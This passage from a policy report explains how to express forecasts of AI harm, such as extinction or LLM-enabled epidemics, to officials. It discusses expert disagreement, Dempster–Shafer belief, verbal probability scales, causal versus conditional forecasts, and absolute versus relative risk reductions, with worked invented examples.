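A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency. They can then use physics to estimate roughly how much energy would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Forecasters of AI harm have no such relationship to extrapolate from. The risk models of Murray and colleagues supply a partial theory for cyberattacks, where the stages are familiar, but anyone modelling a loss of control over AI would have to guess both the stages and their probabilities.

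That leaves personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the numbers mostly measure how much different groups worry.

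Hickman sees the same disagreement as a reason to use numbers, because two people who both say "unlikely" may not notice that they disagree. She imagines one person who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. The first person sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if it happened. Those figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the person's stated total. The error supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have found it if the person had said only "very unlikely" and "more worried".

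Even with a number, people can disagree about what counts as a high risk. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the term "techno-optimist" for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. An official who sees a percentage without a decision threshold can similarly misjudge whether the risk is high.

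People can also score numerical forecasts for accuracy. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) note in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* that standard accuracy measures need both a clearly defined event and a numerical probability. Hickman's example is a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The crowd's forecast was 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while journalists were still reporting that an invasion was unlikely. Russia invaded on 24 February. A long series of such forecasts can show skill, though one success proves little. Friedman (2025) observes in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that national security practitioners rarely state their uncertainty explicitly enough to build up such a series.

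Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can have a good record on ordinary questions and still routinely exaggerate rare risks. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it takes about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster will get the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes about a trillion questions.

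That result arises because only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. A test made up entirely of one-in-a-million events would soon reveal the exaggeration. If someone gave each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, and those forecasts were right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of the events happened. A test of 300 unrelated disasters is feasible in principle, but it would provide no direct evidence about extinction from AI, so the lack of a reference class is a more serious obstacle than the rarity of the event.

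Published estimates might also be too high on average. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor add that under the logarithmic score, a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher numbers. This last point is weaker than the others, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 5.05%, and a risk-neutral official needs the mean anyway.

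The errors matter because the possible loss is so large. In a cost-benefit calculation, an official who puts the risk at 1% when it is really 0.01% will value a measure that removes it at 100 times its true worth. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that even a 1% estimate could justify stopping AI development altogether. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a decision needs much less precision than this suggests, because even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. But someone still has to defend the 1% estimate, and even a well-supported estimate wouldn't show which precautions work.

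The argument is a strong reason not to put a single probability of extinction into a cost-benefit calculation as if someone had measured it, but a much weaker reason to withhold the estimates altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, not to stop publishing, and they tell policymakers to ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' opinions.

### Evidence for, evidence against and the remainder

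A probability of 25% can come from a well-understood risk or from almost complete ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends a method that distinguishes these cases. It uses two quantities from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

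Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. Your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because only two faces are certainly blank. The gap between the two is the share of the die you know nothing about. If you assume the hidden faces resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

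For a forecast of harm, an expert divides 100% among evidence for the disaster, evidence against it and an uncommitted remainder. Suppose an expert considering the $220 billion disaster assigns 1% to evidence for it, 59% to evidence against it and 40% to the remainder (all invented figures). Lohn ignores the remainder and divides the evidence for by the total evidence, which gives a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 59), or about 1.7%. Splitting the remainder evenly between disaster and no disaster would give 21%. The $2 billion measure, which halves the risk, has to cut it by 0.91 points to break even. Halving the risk cuts it by about 0.83 points from 1.7% and by 10.5 points from 21%, so the measure is worth its cost only under the even split.

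| Way of treating the remainder | Risk without the measure | Cut if the measure halves it | Worth $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count none of it as risk (Belief) | 1% | 0.5 points | No |
| Ignore it (Lohn's probability) | 1.7% | 0.83 points | No |
| Split it evenly | 21% | 10.5 points | Yes |
| Count all of it as risk (Plausibility) | 41% | 20.5 points | Yes |

The evidence is the same in every row, so the official's choice depends entirely on how they treat the 40% that the expert doesn't know. A bare "1.7%" would have hidden this. Belief and Plausibility don't determine the choice, but they show that better evidence could change it.

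They can also help explain disagreements. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, sceptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%. The sceptics would need 49.95% evidence against catastrophe, while the concerned group would need only 0.15% and would leave nearly everything else uncommitted. An official would then want to examine the sceptics' evidence for safety, since the two groups would agree on the evidence for danger. The study never asked the forecasters to divide their estimates this way, so this explanation is only a possibility.

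Combining experts' judgments is harder because the result depends on what each expert's remaining weight represents and on the rule used to handle conflict. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both assign the remaining weight to ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 32%, and the Plausibility is 100%. If both treat it as evidence against catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales what is left, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule moves the conflict into ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

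Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is unlikely when they have all read the same papers about AI. For that case Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average. He acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxical results and that experts have had more practice at estimating probabilities. An official could also read "99.7% plausible" as meaning that disaster is nearly certain, when it means that almost nobody has evidence against it.

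Lohn had seen no earlier use of the method on AI risk, so nobody knows whether it would improve officials' decisions. Officials can use its most practical part without any mathematics. After asking for a probability, they can ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. If the answer to both is "weak", they have good reason to distrust a precise percentage.

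### Planning without a probability

When experts decline to estimate a probability, policymakers can still ask what would be damaged, how far the damage would spread and how quickly anyone could respond. The *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers wrote with support from the Montreal AI institute Mila, takes this approach. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé summarise it in a December 2026 OECD blog post, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* The guide advises governments to reduce vulnerabilities, limit the spread of harm and keep the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves. This approach suits cybersecurity, where it may be clear that AI can help with certain attacks long before anyone can estimate how much it will raise losses across an economy.

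The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) draws on a common national security approach that separates risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. In an attack on a hospital, the criminals and their AI tools would be the threat, unpatched software the vulnerability, and cancelled operations the consequence. The hospital can patch its software without knowing how many criminals there are. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already recommended reducing the harm from a given level of AI capability and use, partly because controlling what developers build becomes harder as their number grows.

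This approach reduces the need for probabilities but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose offline backups cost a hospital $1 million a year and would save $50 million in a successful attack. They are worth buying if the yearly probability of such an attack is above 2%. If ordinary criminals already succeed against similar hospitals more often than that, the hospital doesn't need a forecast of AI progress. But a government choosing between hospital backups and vaccine research still has to compare two risks, at least roughly.

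Backups would also do little against a catastrophe that left no hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help even if the existential risk is negligible, and a reader commented that the policies should also be good if the risk is high. Reducing vulnerability easily meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on the harm, and it is least convincing for irreversible harms.

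### Words and the numbers behind them

Government agencies and scientific bodies often express probability in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US intelligence agencies have official scales that give each phrase a numerical range. The US scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203.

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
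| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

A 15% risk is therefore "very unlikely" to a US intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist. An AI adviser who uses such a phrase has to say which scale it comes from.

Even when probability phrases have an official scale, readers may interpret them differently. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports, in 17 languages, and asked what probabilities the phrases conveyed. Readers' answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each phrase, readers' answers moved closer to the official meaning and readers distinguished the phrases more clearly. This pattern held across countries and languages.

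The numbers that define a probability phrase need to be in the same sentence as the phrase. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the US intelligence scale on 924 people online. One group saw the range in brackets after each phrase, another could open the full table in a new window, a third could hover over the phrase to see the range, and a control group saw only the words. The brackets substantially reduced the variation between readers, while the table and the hover text did not. Readers also gave the phrases at both ends of the scale more moderate meanings than many official guidelines do. For a rare AI disaster, this would make the risk seem larger than the adviser meant.

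These were members of the public, and officials might know their own scale better, but professionals can disagree too. *Quantifying the qualities of language* describes declassified research by the CIA, where Sherman Kent pioneered the study of such phrases in the 1960s. In that research, a small group of military airmen differed surprisingly widely in the probabilities they attached to the same terms.

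An agency could also give ranges without words. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read a hypothetical intelligence assessment that used a NATO scale. People who saw words with ranges, or ranges alone, agreed better with the official meanings than people who saw only words. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the numbers.

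Verbal scales also suit AI harm poorly because many of the disputed probabilities are very low. The US scale starts at 1%, so it has no phrase for the two lowest of the five invented forecasters' estimates. The estimates of 1% and 3% are both "almost no chance", and the 10% estimate is "very unlikely". Halving a 3% risk to 1.5% doesn't change the phrase, even though the reduction is worth $3.3 billion a year when the possible loss is $220 billion. A phrase without a number is therefore a poor way to describe a safety measure's effect.

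### A single figure or a range

*Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) notes that the usual recommended replacement for words is numbers, either a precise figure such as 85% or a range such as 65% to 85%. The choice matters in forecasts of AI harm because a precise figure can suggest more knowledge than anyone has.

In *The effects of presenting imprecise probabilities in intelligence forecasts*, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) report three studies comparing single figures with ranges. Participants read mock intelligence forecasts that combined a narrative about the evidence with a numerical probability. When the forecast gave a range, they noticed the extra uncertainty, and the narrative seemed to influence their judgements less. This could make ranges useful in forecasts of AI harm, where a vivid story about a rogue system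 might otherwise influence readers more than a small probability does.

Participants in one of the studies found a range more useful for decisions when the probability was higher, and a single figure more useful when it was lower. Most forecasts of AI catastrophe give low probabilities, so officials may ask for a single figure where experts disagree most. That preference wouldn't show that a single figure leads to better choices.

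Participants who judged a forecast after learning the outcome tended to blame the forecaster less, and to find the source more credible, if the forecast had been a range. This should reassure advisers who worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. But it also gives them an incentive to avoid blame by making the range very wide, and a range such as "between 0% and 50%" won't help an official choose.

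Studies have produced mixed results on whether a range makes a risk seem larger than a single figure does. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites several experiments that found no significant difference, including work by Dieckmann and colleagues on a hypothetical terrorist attack. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* cites Johnson and Slovic, who found that ranges increased perceived risk and that people treated the upper limit as the most reliable estimate. If officials did this with the five forecasters, they would act on E's 10% alone.

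Readers can also underestimate how wide a range is. In an experiment with climate projections, *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* (2018) found that people shifted both ends of the range towards the middle. When the experts were imprecise and also disagreed, the median estimated range was about a third narrower than the range of the forecasts. Forecasts of AI harm are usually imprecise and conflicting too, so an official who sees their range may underestimate how uncertain the forecasters are.

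### A rule for choosing

The right form depends on how often the harm happens and what evidence supports the estimate.

| Type of harm | Evidence | What to give |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, such as online fraud or ordinary cyberattacks | Yearly records, and forecasts that people have scored | A central figure and a range with a stated probability |
| Rare but with precedents, such as a large epidemic | Data on some stages and expert judgement on others | A central probability and the spread of forecasters |
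| Unprecedented, such as extinction through loss of control over AI | Expert judgement only, with estimates that differ more than tenfold | Each group's estimates with their sources, and the strength of the evidence for and against, but no single combined figure |
| Any harm for which informed people won't give even a rough estimate | A plausible account of how the harm could happen | No probability; the vulnerabilities, and the probability at which each protective measure would pay for itself |

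Words can accompany any of these numbers if the number is in the same sentence. Words used without a number should describe the evidence ("no one has observed this outside a laboratory"), not the likelihood. An assessment of how far to trust the evidence belongs in the uncertainty note.

No experiment has tested this rule on forecasts of AI harm. The advice on words has the best support, because several experiments found that printed numbers help. The advice on unprecedented harm depends more on the argument about reference classes than on any study of readers.

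If every credible estimate is on the same side of the decision threshold, the official needs only a sentence saying so. Suppose the measure against the $220 billion disaster cost $200 million a year instead of $2 billion. It would then have to cut the yearly risk by only 0.091 percentage points, and even forecaster A, the least worried of the five, expects a cut of 0.1 points. The fiftyfold disagreement would no longer affect the decision. At the original cost, only D and E expect a large enough cut, so the official needs to see all five estimates. If the measure would also restrict people's freedom, the official has to be able to explain publicly why D and E might be right.

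## Stating how much a safety measure would change the risk

A decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a particular action would change that chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, gives this example in recommending conditional questions, such as how AI capabilities would develop under different investment or diplomatic strategies. It adds that senior officials will probably need to coordinate efforts to link forecasts to decisions, because forecasts are otherwise rarely used in planning.

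The advice to ask conditional questions is sound, but a conditional question can still produce the wrong number. "What is the risk if the law passes?" is a different question from "How much would passing the law change the risk?" Forecasters can give a higher risk if the law passes than if it fails, even when they expect the law to reduce the risk.

### When a useful law looks harmful

Because legislators often act after a near-disaster, the passing of a safety law can be a sign of danger even if the law itself reduces the risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident next year. The government passes a safety law with a probability of 80% if the accident happens and 10% if it doesn't. Without the law, the risk of a disaster in the following year is 5% after an accident and 0.5% otherwise, and the law halves the risk in both cases. With these invented numbers, 10,000 possible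 futures would on average turn out like this:

| | Futures with the law | Disasters | Futures without the law | Disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1,600 | 40 (2.5%) | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| No accident | 800 | 2 (0.25%) | 7,200 | 36 (0.5%) |
| Total | 2,400 | 42 (1.75%) | 7,600 | 56 (0.74%) |

The law halves the risk whether or not there has been an accident, but the risk is more than twice as high in the futures with the law (1.75%) as in those without it (0.74%). This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because two-thirds of the futures with the law follow an accident, compared with about one in twenty of the others. To find the law's effect, an analyst has to compare the same 10,000 futures with and without it. There would be 70 disasters if the law passed in all of them and 140 if it passed in none, so the law cuts the risk from 1.4% to 0.7%.

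A forecaster who answered "1.75% if the law passes and 0.74% if it doesn't" would be giving the correct conditional forecasts, but those are the risks given an observation of whether the law passed, and the official is asking how passing it would change the risk. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on using betting markets to make decisions, draws the same distinction between observing something and doing it. In statistical notation, the forecaster's 1.75% is P(disaster | law), while the official needs P(disaster | do(law)), where "do" means that someone brings the law about whatever the circumstances.

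The error can also make a measure look more effective than it is. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, discusses a 2022 market that implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. A no-fly zone might well lead to a launch, but declaring one might also reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks. Similarly, a government that passes an AI law may be cautious and also hire inspectors and stockpile vaccines. The difference between the forecasts with and without the law would then include the benefits of the inspectors and vaccines.

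These errors can be large. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, describe how US share prices in 2004 rose and fell with the price of a betting contract on President Bush's re-election, which led several commentators to infer that his re-election would raise share prices by about 20%. On election day, leaked exit polls cut his apparent chance of winning by 25 percentage points, and shares fell by 1%, which implies an effect of about 4%. When the real results raised his chance by 60 points that night, shares rose by 1.5%, which implies an effect of 2.5%. The first estimate was five to eight times too high because economic news had been moving both his prospects and the stock market. The election let researchers correct the estimate because share prices respond within minutes, but they will not be able to check the estimated effect of an AI law on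 a rare catastrophe in this way.

### Wording the question

In a randomised drug trial, researchers assign the drug by chance, so the severity of a patient's illness can't affect who gets it. Survey designers can ask forecasters to imagine that a law is similarly adopted or rejected at random.

| Wording | What it corrects | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "If the law passes by the end of 2027, what is the probability of a disaster in 2028?" | Nothing | A warning sign may have led to the law |
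| "If the law passes next month, what is the probability of a disaster in 2028?" | Warning signs that appear after next month | Dangers that legislators already know about, and what the law reveals about the government |
| "Assume that AI systems can do X. What is the probability with the law, and without it?" | Differences in X | Any other cause that the law and the disaster share |
| "Suppose a coin toss tomorrow decides whether the law takes effect. What is the probability in each case?" | Every cause that the law and the disaster share | Forecasters may ignore the coin toss |

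Setting an early date for the law partly solves this problem. Dynomight gives the example of bets on a company's share price two years after its chief executive is fired. If the firing has to happen within a month, a later fall in the price can't have caused the firing. But a hostile new owner might plan both to fire the executive and to ruin the company, and the bets would then make a bad executive look good.

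Fixing other facts in the question is risky too. The question should fix only things that might influence the law and that the law would not influence. If a licensing law works partly by slowing AI progress, a question that assumes the same AI capability with and without the law leaves out part of the law's benefit.

The coin-toss wording is the best choice for most surveys, though it is unclear whether forecasters follow the instruction. Similar wording would make the MIT study's two scenarios and the policy forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's AI Risk Outlook easier to interpret. It would do the same for a dashboard with a switch for each measure, since a user who flips a switch is imagining an action.

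Asking for a separate forecast for each choice can also keep a forecast from being proved wrong by the response to it. A frightening forecast can prompt a law that prevents the harm, which makes the forecast wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls such a forecast a self-defeating prophecy. A forecast of the risk without the law can remain correct even if the government passes the law because of it. The paper cites the IPCC's temperature projections for different levels of air pollution as an example of conditional forecasts.

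Nobody can score a forecast of the risk under an option that the decision-maker rejects. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that a decision-maker who always picks the option with the best forecast does not always reward honest forecasters. A forecaster paid for accuracy might, for instance, exaggerate the dangers of one option so that the decision-maker picks another that the forecaster understands better. The forecaster would lose no pay for exaggerating, because the rejected option would have no outcome to compare with the forecast. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes the remedy of choosing partly at random, so that every option has some chance of selection. In Dynomight's version, the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone who bet gets their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely. On 20,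 the bets count and the decision-maker tosses a coin to choose.

No government will decide at random whether to pass a national AI law, but a regulator could randomly choose which companies to inspect first and then score forecasts of what the inspections achieve.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz propose a method that needs no die. Forecasters consider an event that would change the law's chances of passing but would not otherwise affect the risk of harm, such as the resignation of the law's main opponent over a private scandal. If they think the resignation would raise the chance of the law passing by 20 percentage points and lower the risk of disaster by 0.14 points, they imply that the law would lower the risk by 0.14 ÷ 0.20 = 0.7 points. The method needs precise answers, because an answer of 0.1 or 0.2 points instead of 0.14 would imply an effect of 0.5 or 1 point. Wolfers and Zitzewitz cite evidence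 that people are poor at distinguishing small probabilities from tiny ones.

### The biosecurity study

The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity survey is a rare case in which experts estimated the risk with and without specific measures. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked the 46 experts and 22 generalists how the risk of an epidemic in 2028 would change under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.) Of the 46 experts, 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

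The median expert's estimate of the risk rose from a baseline of 0.3% to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell to 0.4% with model safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders, which together removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the AI capability had added. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that these measures also brought the risk close to the baseline if AI enabled only a tenth of non-experts to make the virus. The 0.4% estimate assumes that all the measures are in place, so an official can't use it to work out what DNA screening would achieve alone.

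The question fixed the AI capability before introducing the measures, so experts had no reason to treat the measures as a sign that AI had become better at biology. But if all the major economies required screening, experts could still have inferred that governments were cooperating unusually well or that the world had just had a bad scare. The 0.85 points are therefore closer to a causal effect than the answer to a plain "if the law passes" question would be, but they may not be one.

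The fall of 0.85 percentage points is also a difference between two medians, which can be far from the fall that a typical expert expects. For example, three experts might expect the measures to cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, from 1.25% to 1.2%, and from 5% to 0.4%. The medians would be 1.25% and 0.4%, as in the study, but the median expected fall would be only 0.1 percentage points. To report a typical fall, a researcher has to calculate the fall each expert expects and then take the median.

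The study's error bars are confidence intervals of the median, so they don't show how much the experts disagreed, but a later survey gives some idea. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

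The later survey also casts doubt on the conditional forecasts. OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists years earlier than most participants in the first study expected, and anyone who stood by the conditional forecast of 1.5% should then have raised their estimate of the actual risk. Parry and colleagues ran their survey after that result, and their forecasters still gave a median of 0.3%, even though the question now counted economic damage as well as deaths. The two panels had different members, and some of the second panel may not have known about o3. Still, conditional forecasts may be a poor guide to what experts will believe once the condition is met.

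An experiment can replace part of the guesswork. Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted the results of a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of the novices with only the internet, 6.6% completed the three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who could also use AI models from mid-2025. The difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%.

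The trial assigned access to AI at random, so it measured a causal effect on laboratory skill, at least for the models of that time. Estimating how a change in skill would affect the risk of epidemics still depends on judgement. If a future trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%.

### Several ways to state one effect

An adviser could describe the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% in any of these ways:

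| Form | Without the measures | With the measures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 1.25% | 0.4% | Down 0.85 percentage points |
| Relative reduction | Not stated | Not stated | Down 68% |
| One in so many | 1 in 80 | 1 in 250 | Left to the reader |
| Same denominator | 125 in 10,000 | 40 in 10,000 | 85 fewer in 10,000 |
| Chance of no epidemic | 98.75% | 99.6% | Up 0.85 percentage points |
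| Over ten years | 11.8% | 3.9% | Down 7.9 percentage points |

The ten-year figures come from multiplying the yearly chances of no epidemic: 1 − 0.9875¹⁰ is about 11.8%, and 1 − 0.996¹⁰ is about 3.9%. The experts estimated the risk only for 2028, so the calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. It also assumes that each year is independent of the others. Neither assumption is safe, because AI capabilities will change over ten years and an epidemic in the third year would probably lead to new controls in the fourth.

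Medical researchers have consistently found that relative reductions are the most persuasive of these forms. In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 2,978 people to one of six descriptions of the same drug. Participants imagined that they had high cholesterol and could take a daily pill, costing $50 a month, that would cut their ten-year risk of heart disease by 30%, from 6% to 4.2%. Of those who saw the relative reduction, 74% chose the pill, compared with 51% to 56% for each of the five absolute forms.

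Carling and colleagues had first asked volunteers how much they minded heart disease, the cost and taking a pill every day, which let them check whether the relative form helped people choose according to their own values. It did not, since it raised acceptance about as much among people who cared relatively little about heart disease (from 46% to 66%) as among those who cared a great deal. Of the volunteers, 63% had at least 17 years of education, so a degree is unlikely to protect an official from this effect.

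Professional experience may not protect them either. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking* reports that 68% of one group of primary care physicians said they would take a drug that cut their risk of cardiovascular death over ten years by 50%. Only 18% of another group said yes when the same benefit was described as a rise from 98% to 99% in their chance of avoiding such a death. The 50% figure leaves out the starting risk, so some of the gap may reflect reasonable guesses by doctors who assumed that risk was higher than 2%, and only the rest would be distortion.

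Readers who see only a relative reduction have to estimate the starting risk. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, a study of readers of a live BBC news story, found that these estimates were right on average, but notes that they may be wrong for distressing topics or widely misunderstood risks. AI catastrophe is distressing, and even specialists' estimates of the starting risk differ by factors of a hundred or more. An official who hears that a measure "cuts the risk of an AI-enabled epidemic by 68%" could therefore imagine almost any number of prevented deaths.

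Relative figures can also exaggerate a measure's drawbacks. Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004), in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, told 952 adults in Michigan about a drug that prevents a bone disease but raises the risk of breast cancer. People were less willing to recommend the drug when the added risk was stated in relative terms. A company opposing an AI law could similarly say that the law would double a service's failure rate, without mentioning that the rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

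Absolute figures don't guarantee understanding. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, the risk of losing several teeth was 4 in 100, and treatment reduced it by a quarter, or by half with antibiotics. Most dentists misread the benefit whether it was given in relative or absolute terms, though slightly fewer did so with absolute numbers. Many who saw the relative form thought treatment would save 25 or 50 patients in every 100, when the right answers were 1 and 2. An adviser can guard against this mistake by stating the result outright: "Out of 10,000 years like 2028, we would expect 125 with such an epidemic without the measures and 40 with them."

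That sentence uses what Carling and colleagues call natural frequencies. In their trial, 86% of the people who saw this form said they understood it well, the highest share for any form. It also avoids the confusion that can come from comparing "1 in 80" with "1 in 250", where the larger denominator means the smaller risk.

The relative reduction is still worth giving as a second figure. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the CONSORT guidelines for medical research, recommends reporting both absolute and relative effects. Relative effects usually vary less between groups with different starting risks, but on their own they can lead readers to overestimate the benefit when the outcome is rare. Because AI catastrophes are estimated to be rare, the adviser should put the absolute change first. These experiments all concerned health, and none involved officials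 or AI. But the arithmetic that makes a 68% cut sound bigger than a cut of 0.85 points is the same in any field, and the gap between the two figures is widest for small risks.

### Overlapping ranges

In the invented case of the $220 billion disaster, all five forecasters expect the safety measure to halve the yearly risk. Their estimates range from 0.2% to 10% without the measure and from 0.1% to 5% with it. On a chart, nearly all of the second range would overlap the first, so an official might wrongly conclude that experts can't tell whether the measure works. The ranges are wide because the forecasters disagree about how dangerous AI is, and this disagreement affects both ranges equally.

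The two ranges would look the same even if the forecasters disagreed about the measure itself. In the last column of this table, the five estimates with the measure are the same numbers in a different order.

| Forecaster (invented) | Without the measure | With it, original case | With it, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| B | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
| C | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
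| D | 3% | 1.5% | 5% |
| E | 10% | 5% | 1.5% |

After the reordering, A and D think the measure would make a disaster more likely. The ranges, medians and means are unchanged, so an official looking at the two bars cannot tell unanimous support from a three-to-two split. The change in risk needs its own display, based on each forecaster's pair of answers. For the original case, it would show that all the forecasters expect a relative reduction of 50%, while their estimates of the absolute reduction range from 0.1 to 5 percentage points.

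In a GovAI report on bioterrorism, Luca Righetti estimates that AI coaching in laboratory work and attack planning would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. His 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without the coaching and 0.15% to 13% with it, so the ranges overlap even though the central estimate rises almost sevenfold. One reason is that both calculations include the chance that an attack "takes off" into an epidemic, which he puts at about 20%, with a range of 10% to 40%. If the true figure is 40%, both probabilities double and the ratio between them stays the same. A modeller should therefore calculate the change within each run of the simulation and report the range of those changes, because subtracting one finished range from the other treats the shared uncertainty as two separate uncertainties.

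People who agree on a measure's relative risk reduction can still disagree about what it is worth, because that also depends on the baseline risk. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* describes a hypothetical treatment that cuts every patient's risk by 25%. Doctors would have to treat 100 typical patients to prevent one bad outcome, but only 20 high-risk patients. A doctor can often find out whether a patient is at high risk, but the official doesn't know whether the world's risk is A's 0.2% or E's 10%.

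### What the measure is worth

A risk-neutral official who trusted a forecaster should pay no more for the measure each year than that forecaster's expected fall in risk multiplied by the $220 billion loss.

| Forecast used | Fall in yearly risk | Value of the measure | Value minus the $2 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 points | $0.22 billion | −$1.78 billion |
| B | 0.25 points | $0.55 billion | −$1.45 billion |
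| C | 0.5 points | $1.1 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| D | 1.5 points | $3.3 billion | +$1.3 billion |
| E | 5 points | $11 billion | +$9 billion |
| Median | 0.5 points | $1.1 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| Mean | 1.47 points | $3.2 billion | +$1.2 billion |

The measure is worth $1.1 billion when calculated from the medians and $3.2 billion when calculated from the means, so an adviser who shows an official only one of these figures has in effect made the decision for them.

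Forecaster E accounts for $2.2 billion of the $3.2 billion, which is more than the measure costs. The official can ask how much weight E's forecast needs to justify the measure. If the other four forecasters share the remaining weight equally, the measure breaks even when E has a weight of about 7%, compared with 20% under equal weighting. An official could therefore adopt the measure without thinking that E is probably right, or even as credible as the others.

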